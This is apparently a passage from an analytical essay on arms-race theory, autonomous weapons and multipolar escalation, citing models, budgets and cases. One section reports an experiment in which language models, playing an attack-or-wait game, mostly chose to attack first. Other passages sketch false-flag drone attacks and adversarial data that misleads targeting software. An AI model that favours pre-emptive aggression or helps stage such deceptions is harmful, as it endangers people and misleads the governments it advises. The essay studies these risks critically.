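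The fit is impressive, but it is a straight line through only four points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that budgets can grow in the same way because of pressure from each country's own arms industry, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Later statistical studies have found only limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson never said exactly what *x* and *y* should measure, so a researcher can keep changing the measure until the equations fit.

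Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they are a poor forecast. They are more useful for working out the conditions under which a build-up would grow without limit, and how a new weapon might change those conditions.

### Two games that look alike

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival accepts limits, and the worst is the reverse. Both sides would rather accept limits together than race.

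The stag hunt is a game with the same choices, but in it both states like mutual restraint best, and each would build only for fear that the other will. It is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The scores in the table are invented.

| What the two states do | Arland's score in a prisoner's dilemma | Arland's score in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Arland builds, Borea holds back | 4 | 3 |
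| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| Arland holds back, Borea builds | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, building gives Arland one more point whatever Borea does. The same is true for Borea, so both build and each scores 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. In the stag hunt, Arland does better by holding back if it thinks Borea is more than 50% likely to do the same, so it needs reassurance about Borea's plans. That reassurance would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because Arland would gain by building even if it were certain that Borea would hold back.

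The game that best describes an autonomous weapons race depends on what a lead is worth. If Arland could sink Borea's whole patrol in one volley, building alone would be very tempting. If Borea could copy Arland's software within months, the lead would be brief, and mutual restraint might well look better than both navies having untested boats in the same strait. Cobben and colleagues had an AI model match a large collection of AI risks to six standard games. Risks that involved several actors with conflicting choices fitted three games each on average, so calling an arms race a prisoner's dilemma is a judgement about the payoffs that needs an argument. A leader who mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will build, which gives the rival a good reason to build too.

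Even a real prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless if it goes on for years. If the scores in the table are yearly, Arland gains 1 point for each year it builds in secret and loses 2 for each year of open racing after Borea finds out. Cheating for two years is then worthwhile only if the race that follows lasts less than one. The prospect of a race discourages cheating if Borea is watching a shipyard, but much less if the ban covers a software setting, which could stay hidden for a long time.

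### A simulated race in autonomous weapons

Richardson's equations leave out technology, budgets and people. In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, added all three to a computer model based on an earlier version of his equations. They drew on interviews with Dutch defence analysts, army specialists and entrepreneurs who build autonomous systems. They use that term for systems ranging from drones that wait for a person's approval to fully autonomous weapons.

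The model has two imaginary states. The leader starts with a larger economy, better systems and faster procurement, while the rising state has faster economic growth. Each state estimates the other's autonomous forces, with an error of up to about 25%. It then decides how large a margin of superiority it wants and spends accordingly. The quality of each state's systems depends on AI research, skilled scientists, and access to chips and sensors.

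Nobody knows the right values for all these quantities, so Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with different combinations of values, simulating 30 years each time. They counted a race whenever a state's defence spending rose by more than 50% in five years, or about 8.4% a year. The winner was the state with the stronger autonomous force at the end, measured by the number of systems times their average effectiveness.

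| Policy | Runs with a race | Races the leader wins | Runs without a race the leader wins | All runs the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap on autonomy for both | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Leader obstructs the rising state | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Both obstruct each other | 0% | No races | 97% | 97% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For example, without any policy, 40% of runs have a race. The leader wins 26% of those runs and 50% of the rest, or about 40% of all runs.

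In the paper's results, about 40% of runs lead to races, although its abstract says most do. In 79% of these races, both states increased their spending enough to qualify as racing. Typically, the rising state sees that it is behind and invests heavily, and the leader responds to protect its lead. The rising state then improves faster because it buys the newest technology, while the leader has a large stock of older systems. Races are more common when both states react quickly, and most intense when the rising state catches up in quality. The worst races occur when the rising state's technology advances rapidly while the leader's economy grows slowly, which fits power transition theory.

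The cap, which keeps a person in the loop, reduces the number of races by about a quarter. In the races that still occur, the leader's share of wins falls from 26% to 12%, which Wilmes and van Waas treat as a serious drawback. But the leader does better when there is no race, and the cap prevents many races, so its chance of winning over all runs falls only from 40% to 38%. Wilmes and van Waas also suggest that a cap could make races worse by pushing both states to compete on numbers. It may make some races more intense, but the table shows fewer races under a cap.

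Obstruction means cutting off the rising state's money, scientists and components. The paper's examples include propaganda against "killer robots", better-paid jobs for the rival's scientists, assassination and export controls. Races fall to 10% of runs when only the leader does this, and disappear when both states do, because then neither can increase its spending fast enough.

### What the simulation assumes

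Wilmes and van Waas represent the leader's stricter ethics by giving it more operators per system and training them for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state has $100 million a year, a boat costs $1 million a year to own and an operator costs $500,000. If the leader uses two operators per boat, each boat costs $2 million and the leader can afford 50. If the rising state uses one operator for every two boats, each boat costs $1.25 million and the rising state can afford 80. The leader's boats would have to be 60% more effective to match the rising state's fleet.

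In the model, this extra human control is almost purely a disadvantage, because there are no battles in which an operator could catch a false alarm or stop an accidental fight. Wilmes and van Waas find that the rising state wins the races in which the leader needs more operators, and suggest that the leader might reconsider its standards. That result follows largely from how they set up the comparison. To support their suggestion, they would need evidence that the operators add nothing useful, which the model cannot provide.

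The model's assumptions determine the result for obstruction to a similar degree. The model omits the cost of the policy, the chance that it fails and the damage to trade. It also omits the anger a government might feel when someone murders its scientists, although in Richardson's equations a grievance makes a state build faster. Goods also get past real export controls, and Wilmes and van Waas themselves mention Dutch microchips that ended up in Iranian drones, which Russia used in Ukraine.

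They also leave out war, diplomacy, alliances, third states and the difference between offensive and defensive weapons. Economic growth stays at a fixed rate, even in a state that spends far more on arms. The 40% figure is the share of the combinations of values they tried that produced races, not the probability of a real race. They admit that some of these combinations look unrealistic, and a different range of values would give a different share. The safest lesson is that slower reactions made races less common in the model, as they would in Richardson's equations. This result depends less on how many operators each side employs than the list of winners does.

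### Whether a race is under way

In 2019 the Dutch peace group PAX saw clear signs of the start of an AI arms race, according to Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre bases his objection on the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In a race it exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%. Growth of 10% a year adds 61% in five years, so this threshold is slightly stricter than the one in the Dutch simulation.

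Military AI was far from meeting the definition of an arms race in 2021. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He argues that AI is a general technology like electricity, and that most of the private money in it has nothing to do with weapons. CEPA argues that profit drives AI competition and that success can be measured in enough ways to support almost any story. Both objections are stronger against an "AI arms race" than against a race in armed drones, which are clearly weapons.

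The American figures have since become much larger. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of a $1.5 trillion request that was 42% above the current year's budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), $54.6 billion of this was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026) found that the $54.6 billion would rank among the world's ten largest national defence budgets.

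Most of the roughly 240-fold increase may reflect a change in accounting, so on its own it is weak evidence of an arms race. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought all the department's uncrewed programmes together for the first time, including training and maintenance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the office had also absorbed Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. DroneXL (2026) notes that Replicator had struggled to meet its delivery targets, which suggests that money alone is not enough to acquire drones quickly.

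Congress may also approve far less than the Pentagon wants. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June, Senate appropriators doubted that another special spending bill would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the new office. That is about 0.6% of the committee's bill, compared with 5% of the Pentagon's request, though the bill is not law and the two totals may not cover the same programmes. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the bill as the largest annual investment of its kind in American history after inflation, but one that would bring defence spending to 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average.

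The Pentagon is also reorganising. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for sending President Trump a candidate to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command needs authorisation from Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), although the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if that does not come. Despite its name, the command will bring together drone programmes in general, many of which involve remotely controlled aircraft.

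China's government has announced increases in its official defence budget of about 7% a year, or about 40% over five years, which is below both thresholds even before adjusting for inflation. The official figure leaves out some military spending and does not show how much goes to uncrewed weapons. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines through Beijing, but outsiders cannot tell from a parade how many China owns or how well they work without an operator.

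Russia raised its defence budget steeply after invading Ukraine in 2022, then planned a small cut, from about 13.5 trillion roubles in 2025 to 12.9 trillion in 2026. Its use of drones has kept growing, with about 22% more Shaheds launched in October 2026 than a year earlier. But Russia is building these weapons to defeat Ukraine, and would probably build them whatever the Pentagon bought.

On this evidence, there is no clear arms race between the United States and China in Wallace's sense. The American budget request would count as abnormal growth if Congress approved it, but China's announced spending is rising at a steady rate. Wallace's test uses total budgets, however, so it could miss even an intense race in autonomous weapons if both countries funded it by moving money from crewed ships to autonomous boats. Better evidence of such a race would be several years of rapid growth in both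 countries' uncrewed forces, with signs that each was responding to the other. Replicator's focus on the Pacific is such a sign on the American side, but China publishes too little to judge whether it is responding to the United States.

The war in Ukraine involves an arms race in the looser sense that biologists use when foxes get better at catching rabbits and rabbits get better at escaping. Jet-powered drones and faster interceptors have followed each other in much the same way, and this would not show up in either side's budget. Scharre thinks states at peace could compete in speed in a similar way, and that this could leave both worse off. His historical example is poison gas, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Both armies ended up suffering more without gaining much.

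Calling military AI a race can change what officials do. Hegseth has said that it will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. (Alignment here means that an AI system does what people intend.) Scharre worries that such language will lead militaries to skip tests, as has happened in programmes with much less at stake. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. An autonomous boat with a similar gap in its testing could kill the other side's sailors during a crisis.

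### Whether arms races lead to war

Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, blamed the arms race for making the First World War inevitable. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* contrasts this with the 1930s, when the problem seemed to be that Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Both accounts are plausible, so single cases can't settle whether arms races cause wars.

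Wallace's 1979 study found a strong statistical link between arms races and war, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. He examined 99 disputes involving great powers and found that 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. But he counted the First World War as many separate wars between pairs of states, which greatly increased the number of wars that followed arms races. Richardson had earlier found a much weaker connection. Historians mentioned an arms race as a cause of only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, although he thought they might have missed some.

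Most researchers now think that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but disagree about whether the races cause wars or merely accompany bitter rivalries. It is hard to tell which is true. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 pairs of rival states. In 50 bitter pairs, 80% race and 40% go to war. In 50 mild pairs, 10% race and 2% go to war. Within each group, racing has no effect on war. A researcher who could not measure bitterness would still find war in 36% of the pairs that raced and only 9% of those that did not.

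Separating the two explanations requires comparing equally hostile rivals, some of which raced while others did not, but such cases are rare. Richardson's equations also omit any decision to attack. He thought endless growth in armaments would end in war, but a critic suggested that bankruptcy was a more natural result. A government might also give up the race and negotiate, or build enough to deter an attack. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming can be the sensible choice even when the rival will respond.

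Richardson thought arms races were most dangerous when they kept speeding up, because a slowing race might be approaching a balance. Later studies have mostly measured how fast spending grows and paid little attention to whether the growth is accelerating. Acceleration would be worth tracking for autonomous weapons, since software and small factories could let a state double its output within months, but secrecy makes it harder to measure than anything else.

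Scharre gives two classic examples of an arms race. The naval race between Britain and Germany was followed by a war between them, but the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union was not. Fear of nuclear retaliation is one likely reason for the difference. The United States and China would face the same threat in an autonomous weapons race, but two small neighbours like Arland and Borea would not.

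## Racing and escalation among three or more powers

Suppose a third state, Cresta, which lies across the water from both Arland and Borea, starts buying armed boats of its own. (All figures for these three states are invented.) Each navy must now react to two rival fleets, either of which might shoot first, and will meet two sets of unfamiliar software at sea. Waltz expected extra rivals to make governments more likely to blunder, while Deutsch and Singer expected them to make each rivalry milder. Richardson's equations and Schelling's threshold can both include more states, but the results depend heavily on how the newcomer changes the other states' behaviour.

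### Richardson's race with more than two states

Richardson himself extended his equations to three states and then to any number. Suppose there are *n* identical states. Each has restraint *a*, grievance *g* and a reaction *k* to every boat that any rival owns. Let *T* be the total number of boats. Every boat slows its owner's building a little and speeds up building in the other *n* − 1 states, so

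yearly change in *T* = (*n* − 1)*kT* − *aT* + *ng*

The build-up settles only if *a* > (*n* − 1)*k*, so each state's restraint must exceed its combined reaction to all its rivals. Differences between the fleets do not affect this condition. The gap between any two fleets shrinks at the rate *a* + *k*, even if the total grows without limit.

If each state has a restraint of 0.5 and a reaction of 0.3, the arms levels of two states settle, because restraint exceeds reaction. With three states they do not settle, because each state reacts to two rivals, and the combined reaction of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 exceeds 0.5. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable.

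This changes if attention is limited. Suppose each state has a fixed amount of alarm and divides it equally among its rivals, so that its reaction to each is *k*/(*n* − 1). Its total reaction is then still *k*, however many rivals it has. The table shows the size of each fleet after ten years if every state starts with 20 boats and has a grievance that adds 4 boats a year.

| States | Each reacts fully to every rival | Each divides its attention equally |
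|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 boats | 20 boats |
| 3 | 123 boats and growing | 20 boats |
| 4 | about 1,600 boats and growing | 20 boats |

No real state would increase its fleet eightyfold in ten years, so the figure for four states mainly shows that the equations would stop describing real behaviour before then. The threshold below which the race settles is more useful, and it lies between the two columns. With three states, the race settles if each state's reaction to each rival falls below 0.25, a reduction of just over a sixth. Four states need a reduction of nearly half.

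Whether attention divides in this way probably depends on what the weapons can reach. If Arland buys short-range boats to guard its border with Borea, Cresta can ignore them. If it buys long-range boats that it can redirect with a software update, both neighbours have to treat the whole fleet as a threat, whichever one Arland had in mind. India, for example, arms partly because of China, but Pakistan has to consider the same weapons.

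Some governments have deliberately reacted to two rivals at once. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. One state can follow such a rule if it is rich enough, but three states cannot all follow it. If each has 20 boats, each wants 40, and once each has 40, each wants 80, and so on until they cannot afford more.

*Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980) predicts an endlessly accelerating race when all three nations are hostile to one another, because each fears that the other two will combine. If two of them openly ally against the third, armaments rise until the weaker side approaches parity, and then both sides reduce them. If one nation signs a secret treaty with each of the others, it disarms at once, while the other two race to parity before they also cut back. Hunter concluded that races between two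 sides would not escalate forever without the fear of third-party alliances. Richardson's equations do not support such a general claim, because they allow two states to race without limit if they react to each other strongly enough.

### What an alliance does to the race

Richardson represented an alliance by setting the allies' reactions to each other at zero. If Arland and Borea become allies, each reacts only to Cresta, while Cresta still reacts to both. The race, which was unstable among three hostile states, now settles at about 46 boats for each ally and 63 for Cresta. Each fleet is still more than twice the size of the 20-boat fleets that two states would have without a third.

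Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, proved a general version for any number of states. A race is stable if the states can be weighted so that each one's weighted restraint exceeds the total weighted reaction its weapons provoke in the others. This condition is no harder to meet when allies stop reacting to each other's weapons, so an alliance cannot destabilise a stable race. It also tends to lower the level of armaments at which the race settles. The same is true if allies only react less to each other's weapons, or if a country becomes neutral.

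The proof assumes that outsiders react no more strongly to the allies than they did before the alliance, and Šiljak admits that they might. In the example, Cresta's reaction to each ally's boats was 0.3. If the alliance frightens Cresta enough to raise this above about 0.42, the race becomes unstable again. A real alliance could easily do that, especially if Arland and Borea link their boats so that both fleets can attack together.

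*Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025) models contests among three players and finds that defenders facing a lone attacker who moves first gain a strategic advantage only if they decide jointly how much to arm. Two small states that choose the size of their drone fleets separately might therefore get less protection than their combined spending suggests.

### First strikes with two rivals to fear

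In the earlier case, autonomous weapons lower Arland's threshold for striking first to 10%, because it would lose 10 by striking and 100 by being struck first. Arland waits if it thinks Borea has a 6% chance of attacking. If Cresta also has a 6% chance, independent of Borea's, the chance that neither attacks is 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4%, and the chance that at least one does is 11.6%, which is above the threshold.

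The effect of extra rivals depends on how much advantage the weapons give to the side that strikes first. At a threshold of 40%, Arland could tolerate eight rivals that each have a 6% chance of attacking, but at 10% it could tolerate only one. These figures assume that the rivals decide independently. If Borea and Cresta would attack only together, the chance of an attack remains 6%.

But if Arland strikes only Borea, it loses 10 to remove an expected loss of only 6, and the same is true of striking only Cresta. Neither attack makes sense alone, just as a first strike made no sense against a single rival. The 11.6% figure justifies a first strike only if one attack can disarm both rivals for a loss of 10. Attacking Borea alone would also leave Arland exposed to Cresta. If Arland used up so many boats that Cresta's chance of attacking rose from 6% to 30%, Arland's expected loss would be about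 40, compared with about 12 if it had waited.

The danger may therefore come from automated defence. A navy can protect itself against several rivals at once by letting its boats return fire automatically. Suppose this setting causes Arland extra accidents equivalent to a loss of 10 but would prevent a loss of 100 in an attack. The setting isn't worthwhile if Arland fears only Borea, but it becomes worthwhile if Arland also fears Cresta. On these assumptions, more rivals give Arland a reason to remove people from the decision to return fire before they give it a reason to attack anyone.

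Air University's *The Problem with Three* illustrates the exposed attacker with a three-way gunfight, or "truel". Mr Black hits a third of his targets, Mr White never misses and Mr Grey's aim is somewhere in between. They take turns, and Black goes first. If Grey hits two-thirds of his targets, Black's chance of being the last man alive is about 40% if he deliberately misses, 31% if he aims at White and 26% if he aims at Grey. If Black kills one opponent, the other gets the next shot at him, but if he misses, Grey and White shoot at each other. This advantage depends on taking turns, so a state that holds back gains less if everyone's weapons fire within the same second.

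### When no bargain satisfies everyone

Two states in Powell's model can always find a peaceful deal if each knows how willing the other is to fight. Gallop (2016) finds that three players sometimes cannot, because their preferences are so far apart that no agreement can dissuade all of them from fighting, even though nobody is bluffing or misinformed.

In a simple example, three states hold 30 islands each, and any two of them together can defeat the third. If each ally loses the equivalent of 5 islands by fighting, a pair that attacks gains 30 islands and loses the equivalent of 10. No other division of the 90 islands prevents this, because some pair always holds 60 or fewer and would gain by seizing the rest. The equal division becomes safe only if each ally would lose the equivalent of at least 15 islands. Weapons that reduce the losses from war could therefore destroy a bargain that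 had kept three states at peace.

An ally such as Borea might still refuse to join, because it would face Arland alone once Cresta was gone. Wagner's argument that the third state rescues the victim relies on this fear. But Motin adds that when one of three powers suddenly collapses, each of the other two has a strong reason to seize its resources first. If a clash between Arland's and Borea's boats wrecked most of Arland's navy, Cresta might move in just to stop Borea from taking everything.

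Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, modelled bargaining among any number of countries whose strength changes over time. They found that the number of countries had no consistent effect on peace, which was easier to sustain when countries were equally strong or when something preserved the existing inequalities. A weapon's effect on stability can still depend on the number of powers. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* found that small and medium-sized missile defences make a nuclear first strike less attractive overall when there are several nuclear powers, but usually more attractive when there are two.

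### Three language models in one game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, directly tested the effect of the number of players, using large language models instead of governments. In each round, every model chose to attack or do nothing, without knowing the others' choices. The game ended after the first attack or after ten rounds, a limit the models did not know about. The outcomes were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a model did best by attacking while the others did nothing.

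Chupilkin ran each version of the game 20 times with each of four models, or 320 games in all. Every game used copies of a single model. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players who can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
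| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% |

Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points (standard error 4.7). Part of the increase arose because one more player could attack. If each model had attacked as often as it did in two-player games, and the players had chosen independently, the share of games with a war would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The remaining 10 points or so reflect a change in behaviour. On average, players attacked in 62% of three-player games, compared with 49% of two-player games. Most of this change came from Sonnet, which never attacked in two-player games.

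More than one player attacked in 51 of the 65 three-player wars, and all three attacked in 33. With three players, the models' written reasoning also mentioned acting first more often and long-term cooperation less often, although Chupilkin cautions that such text does not show with certainty why a model acted as it did.

In the fourth version, two players were told that there would be exactly ten rounds, and every game ended in war. Several models reasoned that they would attack in the last round, that the other side would therefore attack in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

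Allowing two players to exchange messages reduced the probability of war by 22.5 percentage points. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that each side announce an attack one round in advance, while Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust. But the players could not read each other's messages until the second round, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first, compared with 51 first-round wars when messages were not allowed. The models apparently became more cooperative because they knew they would be able to talk, so the result is little evidence of what persuasive messages can achieve. Chupilkin did not test messages with three players, each of whom would have had to reassure two others at once.

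The game also leaves out the main reason a third power might prevent war. The first attack ends the game, so an attacker never has to face the player it did not attack, and nobody can rescue the victim or form an alliance. Doing nothing is riskier with two opponents than with one, and nothing in the rules offsets that risk. The experiment is a fair test of whether models respond to the added risk, but it cannot show whether the restraining effect of a third power would outweigh it.

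Chupilkin says the results are not direct evidence about how real states behave, and treats the games as a way to examine arguments and suggest hypotheses. The models have also presumably learned from textbooks containing the theories they seem to confirm, so their results are not independent support for those theories. Their behaviour would matter more directly if governments took advice from such models, but the differences between models would then matter at least as much as the number of players, since Sonnet was far more peaceful with three players than GPT-5 was with two.

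### More machines that have never met

Accidents between autonomous weapons depend on which programs interact, as well as which states. If two rivals each use three kinds of software, 9 pairs of programs might meet at sea. With three rivals there are 27 pairs, and with five there are 90. Each software update also creates pairs that have never interacted.

If each pair of rival states has a 1% chance per year of a fight that nobody ordered, the chance of at least one such fight among five rival states is almost 10%, because they form ten pairs. This estimate assumes that all five operate close to one another, which is plausible in a crowded sea but not for states on different continents. Allies can reduce the number of hostile pairings between programs by sharing software. If five states formed two blocs and each bloc used one program, there might be only one such pairing, but a fault in either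 program would affect its whole bloc at once.

Adding a third fleet could also create new ways for an encounter to go wrong. If Arland's boats fire at Borea's and a stray shot lands near Cresta's, Cresta's software may classify both fleets as hostile. An officer who had watched the fight develop would be less likely to make that mistake.

### Working out who attacked

When Arland has one enemy, it can usually guess who attacked it. When it has several, drones make identifying the attacker much harder, because they carry no crew and different owners can fly the same type. Suppose Arland initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker was Borea, 30% that it was a militia and 20% that it was Cresta. The wreckage is of a type that only Borea and the militia use. That rules out Cresta, but raises the chance that Borea was responsible only to 62.5%.

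A similar dispute followed a drone attack in Kuwait on 26 November 2026 that killed two Italian technicians who maintained air-defence radar antennas. 凤凰网's *科威特称两名意大利公民在无人机袭击中身亡，伊朗否认并指系假旗行动* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that Italy and Kuwait blamed Iran because of the drone's type and place of manufacture. Iran denied responsibility and said the United States and Israel had staged the attack to raise tensions. The article points out that militias friendly to Iran can operate the same drones, so the country that made a drone may not have launched it. It gives no conclusive evidence of who carried out the attack.

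All of this matters whether or not the drone in Kuwait was autonomous, but autonomy would remove a clue. Investigators can sometimes trace a remotely controlled drone through its radio signals, whereas one that finds its own target may transmit nothing. But the autonomous drone's computer may survive the crash for investigators to study, as one did at Zaporizhzhia.

A government can know who owns a drone without knowing whether its incursion was deliberate. Russian drones have repeatedly entered the territory of EU members, and *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) examines how the ban on using force applies to unintended harm. A government may have to decide whether a drone was sent, strayed or malfunctioned before lawyers can agree on how to classify the incident.

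### Starting a war between others

Doubt about who carried out an attack can allow a third party to provoke a clash between two states that would otherwise have stayed at peace, which is known as catalytic escalation. Many Cold War strategists considered this an unworkable way to start a nuclear war. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible, and that a group without nuclear weapons may find provoking such a war easier than acquiring a nuclear weapon.

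The third party may not even need a weapon, since a false report can provoke a nuclear threat. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a news site falsely reported in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry had time to say the report was fictitious, and nothing worse happened. NTI describes other methods that Johnson has considered, including AI-assisted cyberattacks that spread false information or damage early-warning radars and satellites.

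Autonomous weapons might leave less time to correct mistaken blame for an attack. Suppose a militia tries to start a fight between Arland and Borea by hitting one of Arland's boats with a drone of the type Borea uses. There is a 40% chance that Arland blames Borea, a 25% chance that it then retaliates before learning the truth, and a 50% chance that Borea then hits back. The militia's plan works 5% of the time. If both sides' patrols return fire automatically, so that each of the last two steps has a 90% chance, the plan works about 32% of the time.

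The militia could also try to deceive the software directly. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that carefully altered data can make a neural network misidentify what it sees with high confidence, and that there was no known way to prevent this. The technique would be much harder to use on a moving boat in bad weather than on a photograph, and the militia would need to know a good deal about the boat's sensors, so sending a real drone might be easier.

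A third party also needs a motive. Cresta might want its two rivals to exhaust each other, but it would have to live beside them afterwards, and both would turn on it if they discovered the plot. A militia that neither state can easily find has less to lose. No third party is confirmed to have used an autonomous weapon to start a war between two others. Guilty governments can also claim they were framed, so a rise in such claims would not show that the tactic was spreading.

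A crisis can draw in other states without anyone planning it. Krepinevich's *Lighting the Path Ahead* describes a fictional crisis in 2041 in which Pakistan readies its nuclear forces, India responds, and the United States, China and Russia then begin mobilising too. The scenario shows why an accidental clash between two middle powers might matter to states far away.

### Middle powers and armed groups

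Countries other than the great powers already sell and use many of the relevant weapons. During the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, Pakistan said it had shot down Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions launched by India, and India said some of the drones Pakistan sent were Turkish-made. Neither Israel nor Turkey is a great power by most counts, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop the trade.

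Armed groups have obtained drones as well. For several days in May 2025, drones struck Port Sudan, the Sudanese army's wartime seat of government. The army blamed the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. In August 2025, an armed group in Colombia used a drone in an attack on a police helicopter that killed more than ten officers. Both groups were fighting their own governments, and their drones did not need autonomy to be effective.

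These cases are evidence that uncrewed weapons have spread, but much weaker evidence that autonomous ones have. Adding autonomy may be easy, since minicomputers like those in Russia's drones are cheap and easy to buy. But armed groups may see little reason to add it. A militia with a working radio link and one target a week can use a remote pilot. Autonomy would help it more if its enemy jammed its signals or it wanted to launch many drones at once.

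Middle powers seem more likely to adopt autonomous weapons in large numbers, because they have engineers and money, and their neighbours have jammers. The number of states that own the weapons may therefore be a better guide to accident risk than the number of great powers.

### One, two and several powers compared

The table marks each judgement as modelled, observed or conjectured. "Observed" means the pattern has appeared in real events, usually with uncrewed weapons that were not autonomous.

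| | One great power | Two | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | It has no equal to race, but weaker states and armed groups still acquire drones (observed) | The race settles if restraint exceeds reaction (modelled) | The race is harder to stop unless states divide their attention or form alliances (modelled) |
| First strikes | It can attack weak states at little risk to its own people (observed) | Each side's fear depends on one rival (modelled) | Fears add up, but an attacker is exposed to the others (modelled) |
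| Accidents | Clashes with small states' machines are possible but unlikely to grow into a great-power war (conjectured) | One main pair of rivals can learn each other's habits (conjectured) | There are more untested pairs and more doubt about who attacked (doubt observed, effect on war conjectured) |

Having several powers could either raise or lower the risks of racing and first strikes, depending on an assumption that nobody has measured. A government would need to know whether its rivals were reacting to its whole fleet or only to the part that faced them. The case that several powers are more dangerous is stronger for accidents, because each additional state adds pairs of programs unless it shares software with an ally.

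The effect of alliances is the hardest to judge. In Richardson's equations, alliances calm the arms race. Cioffi-Revilla similarly argues in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* that no level of armament makes deterrence stable among three or more adversaries unless some of them join together. The Stimson Center, by contrast, argues that the United States may raise the risk of a direct conflict by building a bloc against China, and that a system with several powers tends to produce more wars, but mostly civil or small ones. These arguments concern different effects, since a bloc can slow its members' rivalry with one another while making a clash with outsiders larger. If the members have linked their weapons, a signal misread by one ally could bring all of them into the fight within seconds.

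## Effects on nuclear deterrence

A clash that drew in two whole blocs would be most dangerous if their leading members had nuclear weapons. Such states have reason to be careful as long as each expects the victim of a first strike to retaliate. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways an attacker could prevent retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival launched in return. The third method, missile defence, is probably the least promising, because decoys usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could contribute to the other two.

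### Finding and hitting nuclear forces

Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Drones could watch the roads for days, and software could combine their pictures with satellite images and intercepted signals. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can study. Software could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard. In most public studies, the attacker then covers that area with nuclear warheads, so the drones might only find the missiles, not destroy them.

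Horowitz describes sensors placed in advance in narrow waters that submarines have to cross, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Uncrewed vessels could then follow the submarines into the open ocean. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes possible swarms of such vessels, which might surface to report or pass data through underwater stations.

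Bombers and radars are much easier targets. An attacker already knows where the runways and radars are, and a small drone can wreck an aircraft or an antenna.

### Why small errors matter

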